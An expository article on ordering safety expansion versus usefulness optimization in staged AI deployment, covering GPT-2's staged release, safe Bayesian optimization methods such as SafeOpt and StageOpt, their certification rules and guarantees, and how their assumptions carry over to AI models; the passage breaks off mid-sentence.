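# Whether to Widen Safe Limits Before Optimizing Usefulness in Staged AI Deployment

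## The choice between widening safe limits first and optimizing along the way

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system for a few users or tasks at first, then for more as evidence of its safety comes in. Between stages, the developer gathers evidence that would let it open the system to further uses, and improves the system for the uses already open. Both kinds of work need the same engineers and the same months, so someone has to decide how to order them.

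Suppose a company has a new model for writing software. Its safety tests cover only supervised coding, where the model proposes changes and nothing runs until a programmer has read and approved them. Nobody has tested whether the model can safely work overnight unsupervised, whether it can safely be given a database password, or whether students would use it as harmlessly as the professionals in the trial did. The company could spend the next six months on those tests and tune the product afterwards. Or it could start tuning supervised coding now, sell it, and test the other uses one at a time as it goes.

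The model's *operating envelope* is the set of users, tasks, tools and degrees of autonomy for which the company permits it to run. That envelope is currently small. *Expansion* means gathering the evidence needed to widen the envelope, so a closely watched trial of overnight work counts as expansion even though customers are not yet allowed to leave the model running overnight. *Exploitation*, a neutral term in this field, means making and using the system as profitably or helpfully as possible within the current envelope, such as by tuning the assistant on the edits that programmers accept. A *gate* is a decision point between one envelope and the next, at which the company requires stated evidence before it widens anything.

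A required safety check can come well before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

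Several developers have also written down in advance what their gates require. A responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's term for such a published commitment, ties the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for to the safeguards it must have in place before going further. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

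### The dimensions of an envelope

Who has access is the dimension that draws the most attention. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), includes among its examples of safety measures limiting access to vetted users and "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", meaning observation of how the model behaves once it is on sale. The choice of early users also affects what a developer can learn from them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use and suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they share unflattering results.

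Tasks and tools affect a model's safety separately. A coding model may be safe for writing tests but unsafe for changing payment software, and the risk of the same task changes once the model can install packages from the internet. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier finding of acceptable risk. A company that has signed the code and deliberately makes a change large enough to undermine that finding must finish a full new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

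The length of time a system runs unattended also matters, because short supervised trials can miss behaviour that emerges over a long run. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that monitored use by OpenAI's staff revealed behaviour in a long-running model that the company's earlier tests had missed.

That case also shows why it matters whether use is internal or public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with containment in sealed-off computing environments, staff use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external release with protection against misuse at scale. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends much the same progression, from small internal versions through limited experimental settings to full deployment, though it describes such iteration as "an emerging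 and less-explored guardrail".

These dimensions interact, so the order of work matters. Giving an AI a database password may be harmless while a programmer approves every command but dangerous when the AI runs overnight with no one watching. Even with only three settings each, five dimensions produce 243 combinations. No company will test them all with equal care, so it has to choose which to test and when.

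### Three orders

Under an *expand-first order*, the company finishes expansion, or stops it by a set rule, before exploitation begins. Our coding company would spend its half-year testing overnight runs, database access and student users, perhaps with a rule that testing ends when another month of it no longer changes any verdict. It would tune the product only afterward, when it knew which of these uses were safe. It might find that overnight bug-fixing is safe and worth far more than the supervised assistant it had planned to tune. Meanwhile, customers would have an untuned product, and some of the tests would clear uses that nobody turns out to want. If tuning means retraining, the model that customers finally receive will also differ slightly from the one that passed the tests, so the company may need to test again.

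An *interleaved order* alternates the two kinds of work, using what is learned from each to guide the next step of the other. The company tunes supervised coding for a month and sells it. Usage records show that programmers approve nearly every small repair without comment, so the company tests unattended runs of ten minutes, passes a gate, opens them to customers and tunes again. Later it tests hour-long runs. Customers get a good product early, and the company can use what it learns about how people use the product to improve its safety tests. But each round of tuning can disturb the results of the previous round, and it is harder to hold back a release at a gate that comes up every month, with paying customers waiting, than at one that comes up once.

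*Goal-directed expansion* is a stricter interleaved order in which the company tests safety only where it expects added usefulness. Suppose customers keep asking for overnight repair of failing tests and hardly anyone wants the model near a database. The company then tests the safety of overnight repair and keeps database access closed without judging whether it is safe. This avoids a great deal of testing, but it depends on the company's guess about what would be useful, which is least reliable for uses that no one has tried.

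### Staged release, from GPT-2 to the present

The language of stages came into AI policy with GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and withheld it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and published a version with 117 million parameters instead. In May it released a version with 345 million and gave the procedure a name: staged release, "the gradual release of a family of models over time". Two larger versions went to partners in AI and security research for study. The public got one of these, with 774 million parameters, in August and the full model in November, about nine months after the start. (Later documents put the two smallest versions at 124 and 355 million; the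 original counts were wrong, as a note in OpenAI's code repository, *gpt-2*, explains.)

In August OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. Neither did. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase from the 774-million version to the largest as a reason to go ahead. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

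The value of that evidence is open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and nine months without visible abuse of weaker models is only weak evidence about a stronger one. Other groups had also released larger models since August, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. GPT-2 hardly raised the question of whether to widen safe limits before optimizing, because the largest model existed before the first stage began and OpenAI spent the months between stages studying the models' risks, with no product to tune. The question arises once a developer sells a system and changes it between stages.

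The meaning of "staged release" has since changed. In 2019, each stage was a bigger model that the public could download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) already defines the term more loosely, as releasing a system in stages over a set period, with time between stages for monitoring and research on harms. It adds that there is no standard interval and that serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Today the phrase mostly refers to gradually giving more people access to one model that runs on the developer's own servers. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September 2026. That restriction limited who could use the model and did not involve a series of smaller versions.

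### Safe exploration

Researchers have studied the choice of order formally in a different literature, on safe exploration, the study of how to learn by trial when some trials could do harm. Work on it in control engineering and reinforcement learning goes back at least to 2008. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses a physician choosing among many therapies as its motivating example. The physician does not initially know how effective or safe each therapy is, so begins with well-studied ones and moves outward to similar ones.

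Put formally, every setting *x* has an unknown usefulness *f*(*x*) and one or more unknown safety scores *g*ᵢ(*x*). The task is to find the setting with the greatest usefulness,

max *f*(*x*) subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *h*ᵢ for every *i*,

without ever trying, even once, a setting whose safety score lies below its threshold *h*ᵢ. The search starts from a *safe seed*, a set of settings already known to be safe. For the coding company, supervised coding is the seed. Algorithms before 2018 interleaved expansion with the search for usefulness; Sui and colleagues split the two into separate stages and reported better results.

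The formal problem fits AI deployment well in some respects but badly in one, because a company that retrains its model changes the functions *f* and *g*ᵢ themselves. In the formal problem these functions are fixed, though unknown, so finding a more useful setting doesn't change the safety of any other setting.

### Two questions that the order does not settle

One of these is whether to release the model at all, which was much of the quarrel over GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for release because, it said, that side had so far received little thoughtful input. In the formal problem, the equivalent question is whether a safe seed exists. Sui and colleagues have to assume one, because without it their method cannot identify any setting as safe with high probability.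 If a developer finds no acceptable use for its model, it has no safe limits to widen, and the choice between widening first and optimizing along the way does not arise.

Expanding the safe region first is not necessarily more cautious than optimizing along the way. People who assume it is are confusing the order with the strictness of the threshold. The experimenter fixes the threshold *h*ᵢ beforehand, and the staged algorithm enlarges its safe region in the same way as the interleaved one it builds on. A company that expands first with a lax threshold can therefore be less cautious than one that interleaves with a strict threshold.

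In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, even though OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI still defended a phased release because there might be risks it had not foreseen, especially if people combined the model with other tools. Staging a release in this way guards against the chance that the tests behind the threshold were incomplete.

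### Three tests for an order

The first consideration is the strength of the safety guarantee, meaning the probability that every use, including trial uses, stays above the threshold, and the assumptions behind that probability. Sui and colleagues prove that every use stays above the threshold with high probability, provided that safety does not change too abruptly between neighbouring settings. For language models, the guarantee usually rests on an argument rather than a theorem. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

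Efficiency is the next test, and the result depends on which kind of regret is measured. *Cumulative regret* is the total usefulness lost over the whole period, compared with making the best safe choice from the start. *Simple regret* is how much less useful the final choice is than the best safe one. The coding company that widens its safe limits first adds to its cumulative regret every month its customers wait for a better assistant, but it may end with less simple regret than a rival that began tuning at once and never explored overnight work.

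The last consideration is whether anyone would notice that the chosen order had gone wrong, and whether they could undo it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their public release to comply with a government directive, as O'Brien reported. Stability AI lost that option with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It had planned to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a copy. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and the remaining stages no longer controlled access to the model.

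## How a system is certified safe one step beyond its present limits

Whichever order a company chooses, it eventually has to approve a setting that nobody has tried. The expand-first and interleaved algorithms both infer the safety of such a setting from test results at neighbouring settings.

A setting *x* is safe if its safety score *g*(*x*) is at least a threshold *h*. Nobody can see *g* directly, and a trial at *x* returns only a noisy measurement of *g*(*x*). Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) explain in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that a safe seed is not enough by itself, because if *g* can take any value at any setting, the only way to find out whether a setting is safe is to try it. The seed doesn't have to perform the task well. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational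 cost* that for a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, settings that barely move the arm are enough to start from.

Most of these algorithms turn measurements into bounds with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole curve from a few noisy points. For every setting it gives a best estimate *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. The lower and upper confidence bounds are

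*l*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) − *β*·*σ*(*x*) and *u*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *β*·*σ*(*x*),

where the number *β* sets how wide the band is. The other ingredient is the Lipschitz constant *L*, a cap on how fast safety can change between neighbouring settings. If *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between two settings, their safety scores differ by at most *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′).

The *certified safe set* contains the settings whose safety, on a cautious reading of the data, lies above the threshold. A new setting *x*′ joins it if some *x* already in the set satisfies

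*l*(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

*x*′ is certified safe if the lowest credible safety score at *x*, minus the most that safety could drop between *x* and *x*′, still clears the threshold. If there are several safety scores, *x*′ must pass on every one.

### A worked example

Suppose the coding company measures its settings in hours of unattended work and sets the threshold at *h* = 0. It has tested three-hour runs, found a lower bound of 0.5 on their safety score, and believes *L* is 0.2 per hour. A 5.5-hour run is 2.5 hours longer, so its score can be at most 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 lower, which puts its lower bound exactly at the threshold. The rule therefore certifies runs only up to 5.5 hours.

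The company can extend the limit in two ways. More trials at three hours might raise the lower bound there to 0.7, which would certify runs of up to 6.5 hours. Or it could try the newly certified 5.5-hour runs. If it found a lower bound of 0.3 there, the limit would move to 7 hours. The steps get shorter as the company nears the true safety limit. If the real score at 7 hours is 0.04, no amount of testing at that setting can certify runs longer than 7.2 hours.

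If the true *L* is 0.5, the score at 5.5 hours could be as low as 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.75, so the certificate does not guarantee safety. The company should have stopped at 4 hours. It could not have learned this from its three-hour trials, because trials at a single setting give no information about the slope.

Even with the right *L*, the rule can miss good settings because it moves outward from the seed and cannot cross an unsafe gap. If runs of eight to ten hours were unsafe and longer ones safe again, the company would never certify the longer ones. Sui and colleagues therefore define the goal as the best setting that can be reached safely from the seed, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall.

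### Choosing where to test

Testing a certified setting helps widen the envelope only if a good result would certify a new setting. Certified settings that meet this condition are called *expanders*. Formally, *x* is an expander if some uncertified *x*′ satisfies *u*(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*. This is the certification rule with the upper bound *u*(*x*) in place of the lower bound.

Suppose the upper bound for three-hour runs is 0.9. With *L* back at 0.2, the best possible results from further three-hour trials would certify runs of up to 7.5 hours, past the current limit of 5.5, so three hours is an expander. One-hour runs, with an upper bound of 0.7, could certify nothing past 4.5 hours. More one-hour trials might reassure the company but would not widen the safe limit. Both orders use expanders, but they differ in whether expanders must compete with useful-looking settings for the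 next trial.

### When a trial has lasting effects

So far a bad result has meant one bad run, after which the company can go back to three hours. Recovery is harder in many other systems. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the ability to return. An environment is *ergodic* if the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical systems are not ergodic, so Moldovan and Abbeel accept a plan only if, whenever someone calls the learner home, it can return with at least a chosen probability.

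They also give counterexamples to simpler definitions. Listing the safe states isn't enough, because a plan that passes through a state a few times may be safe when one that keeps returning to it is not. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. If the way back is to the left in one possible world and to the right in another, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in, setting out is unsafe even though a return route exists in both.

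*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines this idea with the Lipschitz rule and tests it on a rover exploring unknown terrain. Before the rover enters a new location, that location must satisfy the certification rule. It must also be *reachable*, meaning that the rover can get there from its present safe set, and *returnable*, meaning that the rover can get back through certified locations only. A flat ledge that is safe to stand on but has no safe way off is not returnable.

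That method assumes that the rover always moves as commanded. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends both conditions to moves with random outcomes, such as when wheels skid. On the way to a new state, the robot must not be able to slip into a state that is unsafe or has no guaranteed way back. This extension still requires the probability of each slip to be known in advance.

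### What the guarantee promises

If the usual theorem's assumptions hold, the whole exploration is free of unsafe trials with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where the experimenter chooses *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finishing without an unsafe trial.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) proves by induction that every certified setting is safe if the confidence bounds hold. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose that everything certified so far is also safe, and that the rule now certifies *x*′ from its neighbour *x*. Under the confidence bounds, *g*(*x*) is at least *l*(*x*). Safety can fall by at most *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) between the two settings, so *g*(*x*′) ≥ *l*(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*, and *x*′ is safe. The guarantee is probabilistic only because the confidence bounds are, and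 they hold everywhere and at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

Each step of the proof depends on an assumption. The seed must be safe. Measurement errors must average zero and rarely be large. The assumed *L* must be at least as large as the true one, and *g* must not change. If actions have lasting effects, the state each action leads to must also be known.

The number *δ* covers only bad luck in the measurements, not the chance that one of the assumptions is false. A company that sets *δ* at 1% but is only 80% sure of its *L* can count on about a 79% chance of safety (0.99 × 0.80), because the theorem doesn't apply if *L* is wrong.

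### When the constants are guesses

The width of the confidence band matters as much as *L*. In a standard formula,

*β*ₜ = *B* + *R*·√(2(*γ*ₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/*δ*))),

*R* describes the size of the measurement noise, and *γ*ₜ₋₁ is the most information that *t* − 1 trials could give about the curve. *B* is an upper limit on the curve's norm, which measures how much the curve wiggles overall. Setting *B* too low by some amount makes the band too narrow by that many standard deviations.

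Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of skipped the formula and used a rule of thumb, often *β* = 2 or 3. They tested the effect by running the standard interleaved algorithm 10,000 times on a test function with known properties and a valid *L*. The algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs when *β* was fixed at 2, and in none when *β* was computed from the true norm. When the formula was used with too low a norm, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the chosen *δ* of 1% should have allowed only about 100.

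All three counts come from a single function, so they can't be used to estimate failure rates for other functions. Fiedler and colleagues also checked the *β* = 2 band on 100 functions, and it failed to contain the true curve in 27% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The rule of thumb therefore rarely fails for some functions but fails most of the time for others, and the user doesn't know in advance which kind they have.

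Computing *β* properly only moves the difficulty to the norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a limit on it from what engineers usually know about a system. A very generous limit doesn't help much either, as the band can become so wide that the algorithm certifies nothing new and gets stuck. They propose dropping the norm from the safety rule and relying on *L* together with a cap *E* on the measurement error. If a trial at *x* returned the value *y*, the new rule certifies *x*′ when

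*y* − *E* − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

If *L* and *E* are right, no trial is unsafe, and the guarantee needs no *δ*. However, this approach comes without a proof that the algorithm will explore everything it safely could.

Engineers can at least picture *L*, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that it might come from known physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials of the real system is circular when no violation is acceptable, because those trials must already be safe. Guessing high is the cautious choice, but it shrinks the region that can be certified. In the coding example, *L* = 1 would certify only half an hour beyond the three-hour runs. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), which deals with settings made up of on/off switches, reports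 experiments in which too high an estimate of *L* kept the certified region from reaching the true boundary.

Later work tries to replace the guesses with estimates. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random curves that fit the measurements so far and use those curves' norms to set a limit on the true curve's norm. Their guarantee is weaker, since it allows for the chance that this limit is wrong. It also requires the true curve's norm to behave like one more random draw from the same source, which is hard to check because the true curve is unknown. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do without a separate limit on smoothness and derive the bounds directly from simulated curves, which may contain sudden jumps. They used the method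 to tune a real pendulum without a safety violation. The bounds cover only the kinds of jump that the user included in the simulation.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes an algorithm that caps the rate of violations rather than ruling them out. It widens its safety margin when violations are too frequent and narrows it when they are rare. This suits harms that a company can detect and tolerate, such as a coding assistant breaking a test suite. It does not work for harms that must never happen, because the algorithm learns from violations.

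Practice has been slow to change. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review published in September, finds that most applications still fix *β* at a constant. It adds that this may produce useful "cautious" behaviour even where the theorem no longer applies, which seems fair. Fixing *β* is a sensible habit, but a company that does so shouldn't quote the theorem's 1 − *δ* guarantee.

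### How far the assumptions carry over to AI models

The proof applies to a robot arm or a language model whenever someone can define a distance between settings, cap the slope and measure the score. The best case is one unchanging model with a single numerical setting, such as hours of unattended work. The mathematical rule applies there, even if *L* is still partly a guess. For changes of task, tools or the model itself, there is no agreed distance to put into the formula, so talk of moving one step beyond the tested region is an analogy.

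A developer's natural starting point is its previous release. If it is only giving the same model to more people, that release comes close to a seed in the formal sense, but the developer still needs evidence that the old settings were above the threshold, and an absence of complaints is not enough. A new model is different because retraining changes *g*. To carry the old record over, the developer would need a cap on how much safety can change between versions, which it doesn't have before testing. As with the arm that barely moves, it is safer to start the new model where it can do very little, for example with a programmer approving every command.

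Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that a harmful task takes ten steps in a row and that a model completes each step independently with probability *p*. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, that probability rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, and a developer watching the trend would see almost no change. As *p* rises from 0.9 to 1, it rises from 35% to 100%, a slope more than a hundred times steeper. The curve is continuous, and a large enough *L* would cover it, but a developer who estimated *L* from the early, harmless part would certify far too much as safe.

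Tools raise a related problem, because access to a database is either on or off. One can define distance as the number of switches that differ, but then *L* has to be at least as large as the greatest loss of safety that any single switch can cause. If the database password is very dangerous, *L* is so large that the rule won't certify even a harmless spelling checker. Giving each switch its own constant solves that, but the company would then need to know the constant for the password, which is what it wanted to find out.

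The theorem also takes for granted that every trial measures *g*, with errors that average out. Tests of AI models often measure a stand-in, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests written by the testers. If the stand-in makes the model look safer than it is, more tests only make the company surer of the wrong number. Suppose that the three-hour score in the coding example is too high by 0.3. The true lower bound is then 0.2, and the certified limit should have been 4 hours instead of 5.5. The rule with the error cap *E* can absorb a bias of this kind, provided that someone can say how large the bias might be. For a harm that no test touches, nobody can, and neither version of the rule applies. (Rare harms that tests can detect are a problem of sample size, which comes later.)

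Users adapt, so *g* changes over time. They find new ways around a model's safeguards and share them, which makes the same setting less safe even though the developer has changed nothing. The standard algorithms keep the tightest bounds found so far, so the certified set never shrinks, which is a mistake if *g* drifts. Correcting for drift is mathematically easy if its rate is limited. If safety can fall by at most 0.05 a month, the developer subtracts 0.05 for every month since the last test. The three-hour certificate, with its margin of 0.5, then expires after ten months, and the 5.5-hour certificate, which had no margin, expires immediately. But a steady monthly limit is a doubtful assumption when people can publish a working attack overnight. Developers should therefore give certificates an expiry date, though they cannot derive that date from the theory.

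Returnability carries over fairly well to a hosted release, because the developer can withdraw it. The return must also be possible before anyone knows what has gone wrong, as the example of the left and right routes shows. A plan that closes the model to all users meets this condition more easily than one that first requires the company to identify the dangerous feature. But withdrawal doesn't undo what users have already done with the model.

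Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the "fatal states" of safe reinforcement learning, which a learner can enter but never leave. Read strictly, the returnability condition forbids entering such a state, so it rules out releasing the weights of even a harmless model, which is too strict to be a sensible policy. A developer could instead require that everything that can happen after the release is safe, so that nobody needs to go back. This is much harder than certifying one more step, because whoever downloads the weights chooses the tasks, the tools and the degree of supervision, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer would have to certify all of those settings before the first download.

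## Widening the limits first and optimizing afterwards

Sui and colleagues designed StageOpt (2018) as an alternative to SafeOpt, the interleaved algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Both algorithms certify settings by the rule in the previous section but choose the next trial differently. SafeOpt keeps one list of expanders and another of certified settings that might still be the most useful. It then tries the setting with the widest confidence interval on either list, a rule that *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* extends to several safety scores. StageOpt chooses only from the expanders until expansion is over.

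### StageOpt step by step

At each trial of the first stage, StageOpt updates the confidence bounds, recomputes the certified safe set and identifies the expanders. It then tries the expander with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds, *u*(*x*) − *l*(*x*).

In the coding company's example, three-hour runs have bounds of 0.5 and 0.9, a gap of 0.4. Nobody has tried 5.5-hour runs, the longest certified so far, so their bounds are further apart, at 0 and 0.8. The company therefore tries 5.5-hour runs next. It doesn't consider one-hour runs because they are not expanders.

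The stage ends when the widest gap among the expanders falls below a tolerance *ε*, which the experimenter chooses in advance. With *ε* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.2 per hour, more trials at any certified length would raise its lower bound by less than 0.1. That would extend the limit by less than half an hour, so the company stops.

In the second stage, StageOpt optimizes only usefulness. It tries the certified setting with the highest *μ*(*x*) + *β*·*σ*(*x*), where *μ* and *σ* now describe the usefulness *f* instead of safety. A setting can score high because earlier trials there went well or because there have been few trials near it, so StageOpt keeps returning to little-tested settings. The certified set could still grow during this stage, though Sui and colleagues consider that unlikely.

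### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem covers expansion. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every trial is safe, and after *t* trials StageOpt has certified everything that it could reach from the safe seed by measuring safety to within *ε*. Here *t* is the smallest whole number for which

*t* / (*β*ₜ² · *γ*ₙₜ) ≥ *C*·(*N* + 1) / *ε*².

*N* is the number of settings that perfect measurements could ever certify from the seed, and *n* is the number of safety scores. The width factor *β* and the information limit *γ* come from the formula for the confidence band, and *C* = 8/ln(1 + 1/*R*²) depends only on the measurement noise *R*.

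In the proof, further trials narrow the gaps while the certified set stays the same. Once every expander's gap is below *ε*, either the set grows or nothing within reach is left to certify. The set can grow at most *N* times, so the total number of trials is roughly *N* times the number needed to bring the gaps below *ε* once. Halving a gap takes about four times as many trials, which is why *ε* is squared in the formula.

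This bound is impractical for planning how many trials to run. In the synthetic tests described below, *R* was 0.05, which makes *C* about 1.3. If 100 settings are within reach and *ε* is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 13,500. Even if *β*²*γ* were only 1, the theorem would require about 13,500 trials, whereas Sui and colleagues ran 100.

The tolerance also leaves some barely safe settings uncertified. This usually matters little, but if a narrow strip of these settings leads to a large safe region, StageOpt can miss the whole region.

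The second theorem covers usefulness. After enough trials in the second stage, StageOpt has very probably tried a setting whose usefulness is within a second tolerance, *ζ*, of the best in the region that the first stage certified. The possible shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. Because the comparison is only with that region, the theorem does not guarantee that a long second stage will make up for a first stage that stopped too soon.

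### Why separate the stages

SafeOpt, unlike StageOpt, has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about usefulness, and the result can depend on the units. Suppose the coding company is unsure of a setting's safety score by 0.4 and of its revenue by $300 a month. If the company measures revenue in dollars, the uncertainty about revenue is larger and determines the next trial. If it uses thousands of dollars, that uncertainty is only 0.3, so the uncertainty about safety determines the next trial instead. Rescaling both to a common range would help, but someone would have to pick the range before knowing how much either quantity varies.

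Safety and usefulness may also call for different measurements. Sui and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which researchers first ask the patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable. Without separate stages, the researchers would have to measure both comfort and benefit every time. An AI developer is in a similar position, since the security specialists who try to break a model are rarely the people who study which of its edits customers accept.

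The second stage can use any method that searches within a given set. Sui and colleagues apply this to treatments that patients can compare but not score. They keep the first stage unchanged and replace the second-stage rule with one that learns from whether patients found each treatment better than the last.

All of these are reasons of convenience and efficiency, not of safety.

### Tests on synthetic functions

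To compare the two algorithms, Sui and colleagues drew 30 random combinations of usefulness and safety functions on a grid of 625 settings. They ran each algorithm for 100 trials from each of 10 random safe seeds. StageOpt stopped expanding when its certified set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. They did this in three scenarios: one safety function, three safety functions, and comparisons in place of usefulness scores. In all three, StageOpt expanded its certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good setting sooner.

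StageOpt's advantage was modest. Both algorithms expanded in much the same way for the first 40 trials, and they performed about equally well in a simpler example with one safety function. The set-up may also have helped StageOpt. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as usefulness, and SafeOpt has trouble with this kind of mismatch, but a SafeOpt user could have rescaled them. Sui and colleagues also scored each algorithm by the best setting it had found so far, so usefulness lost during expansion did not lower its score.

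A third competing method did much worse. It controls the risk of each trial separately, so to keep the total risk at 10% over 100 trials, Sui and colleagues had to limit the risk to 0.1% per trial. That limit restricted the method's choices so much that it failed to find the best setting.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) points out that these tests left out the constant *L* and used only the Gaussian process to decide what was safe. The theorem about what StageOpt can reach depends on *L*, so the tests do not directly check that theorem.

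Amani and colleagues ran their own comparison with *L* included. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, also expands first, but its first stage tries random settings from the safe seed instead of looking for expanders. When the seed was large, SGP-UCB lost less usefulness per trial than either StageOpt or SafeOpt. StageOpt did comparatively well with a medium-sized seed, and SGP-UCB did badly with a small one because it could not learn enough about safety to expand. Skipping the first stage gave poor results with every seed. These results are good evidence for deliberate expansion, but not for doing all of it first, since SafeOpt also expands deliberately.

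### A trial with one patient

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to treat a patient with tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs. Over ten weeks, they ran 564 trials in which a 32-channel electrode stimulated the patient's spinal cord to help with gripping. They used StageOpt to choose the pattern of stimulation across the electrode, but searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths exhaustively.

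StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, so expansion took up more than half of the treatment. After about 400 trials, StageOpt's patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best choice.

That is an encouraging result for one patient, but the researchers tried no other algorithm in the clinic, so we can't tell whether SafeOpt would have done as well. The late improvement may also have come from ten weeks of gripping practice, which could have changed how the patient responded to a given pattern. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes this response stays the same.

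Newer simulations suggest that the second stage can fail even when the first has gone perfectly. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, gave several standard algorithms the true safety boundary, so that they only had to find the best stimulation. The algorithms were unreliable when the benefit was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the measurement noise, because they spent too many trials at the edges of the range. For the smallest benefits, the optimistic rule that StageOpt uses in its second stage did no better than random choice. Discouraging trials at the edges largely solved the problem. A company looking for small gains in a noisy measure of customer satisfaction could have the same problem.

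### Knowing when to stop

Stopping expansion earlier or later does not affect safety, because every certified setting has passed the same rule. Stopping too early leaves good settings undiscovered, and stopping too late wastes trials that the organization could have used to make the system useful.

Researchers have mostly used simple stopping rules. Amani and colleagues ignored the stopping time in their own theorem and ended the first stage when the certified set had not grown for 20 trials, or after 100 trials. Such a plateau is easy to see, but the certified set can stay the same for many trials while the gaps narrow, and then grow. The coding company might test 5.5-hour runs for ten weeks without moving the limit, and stop a week before it would have had enough evidence to allow 7 hours. The *ε* rule avoids this mistake because it depends on how much could still change with more trials.

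However, the *ε* rule doesn't account for usefulness, so it keeps a rover measuring slopes even in areas with nothing worth collecting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) therefore adds an early-stopping test to its algorithm, SNO-MDP, which extends StageOpt to systems that move from one state to another.

The test makes a deliberately unfair comparison. The algorithm works out the best plan for an imaginary rover that may go anywhere that could still prove safe. In that calculation, the reward at a place *s* is

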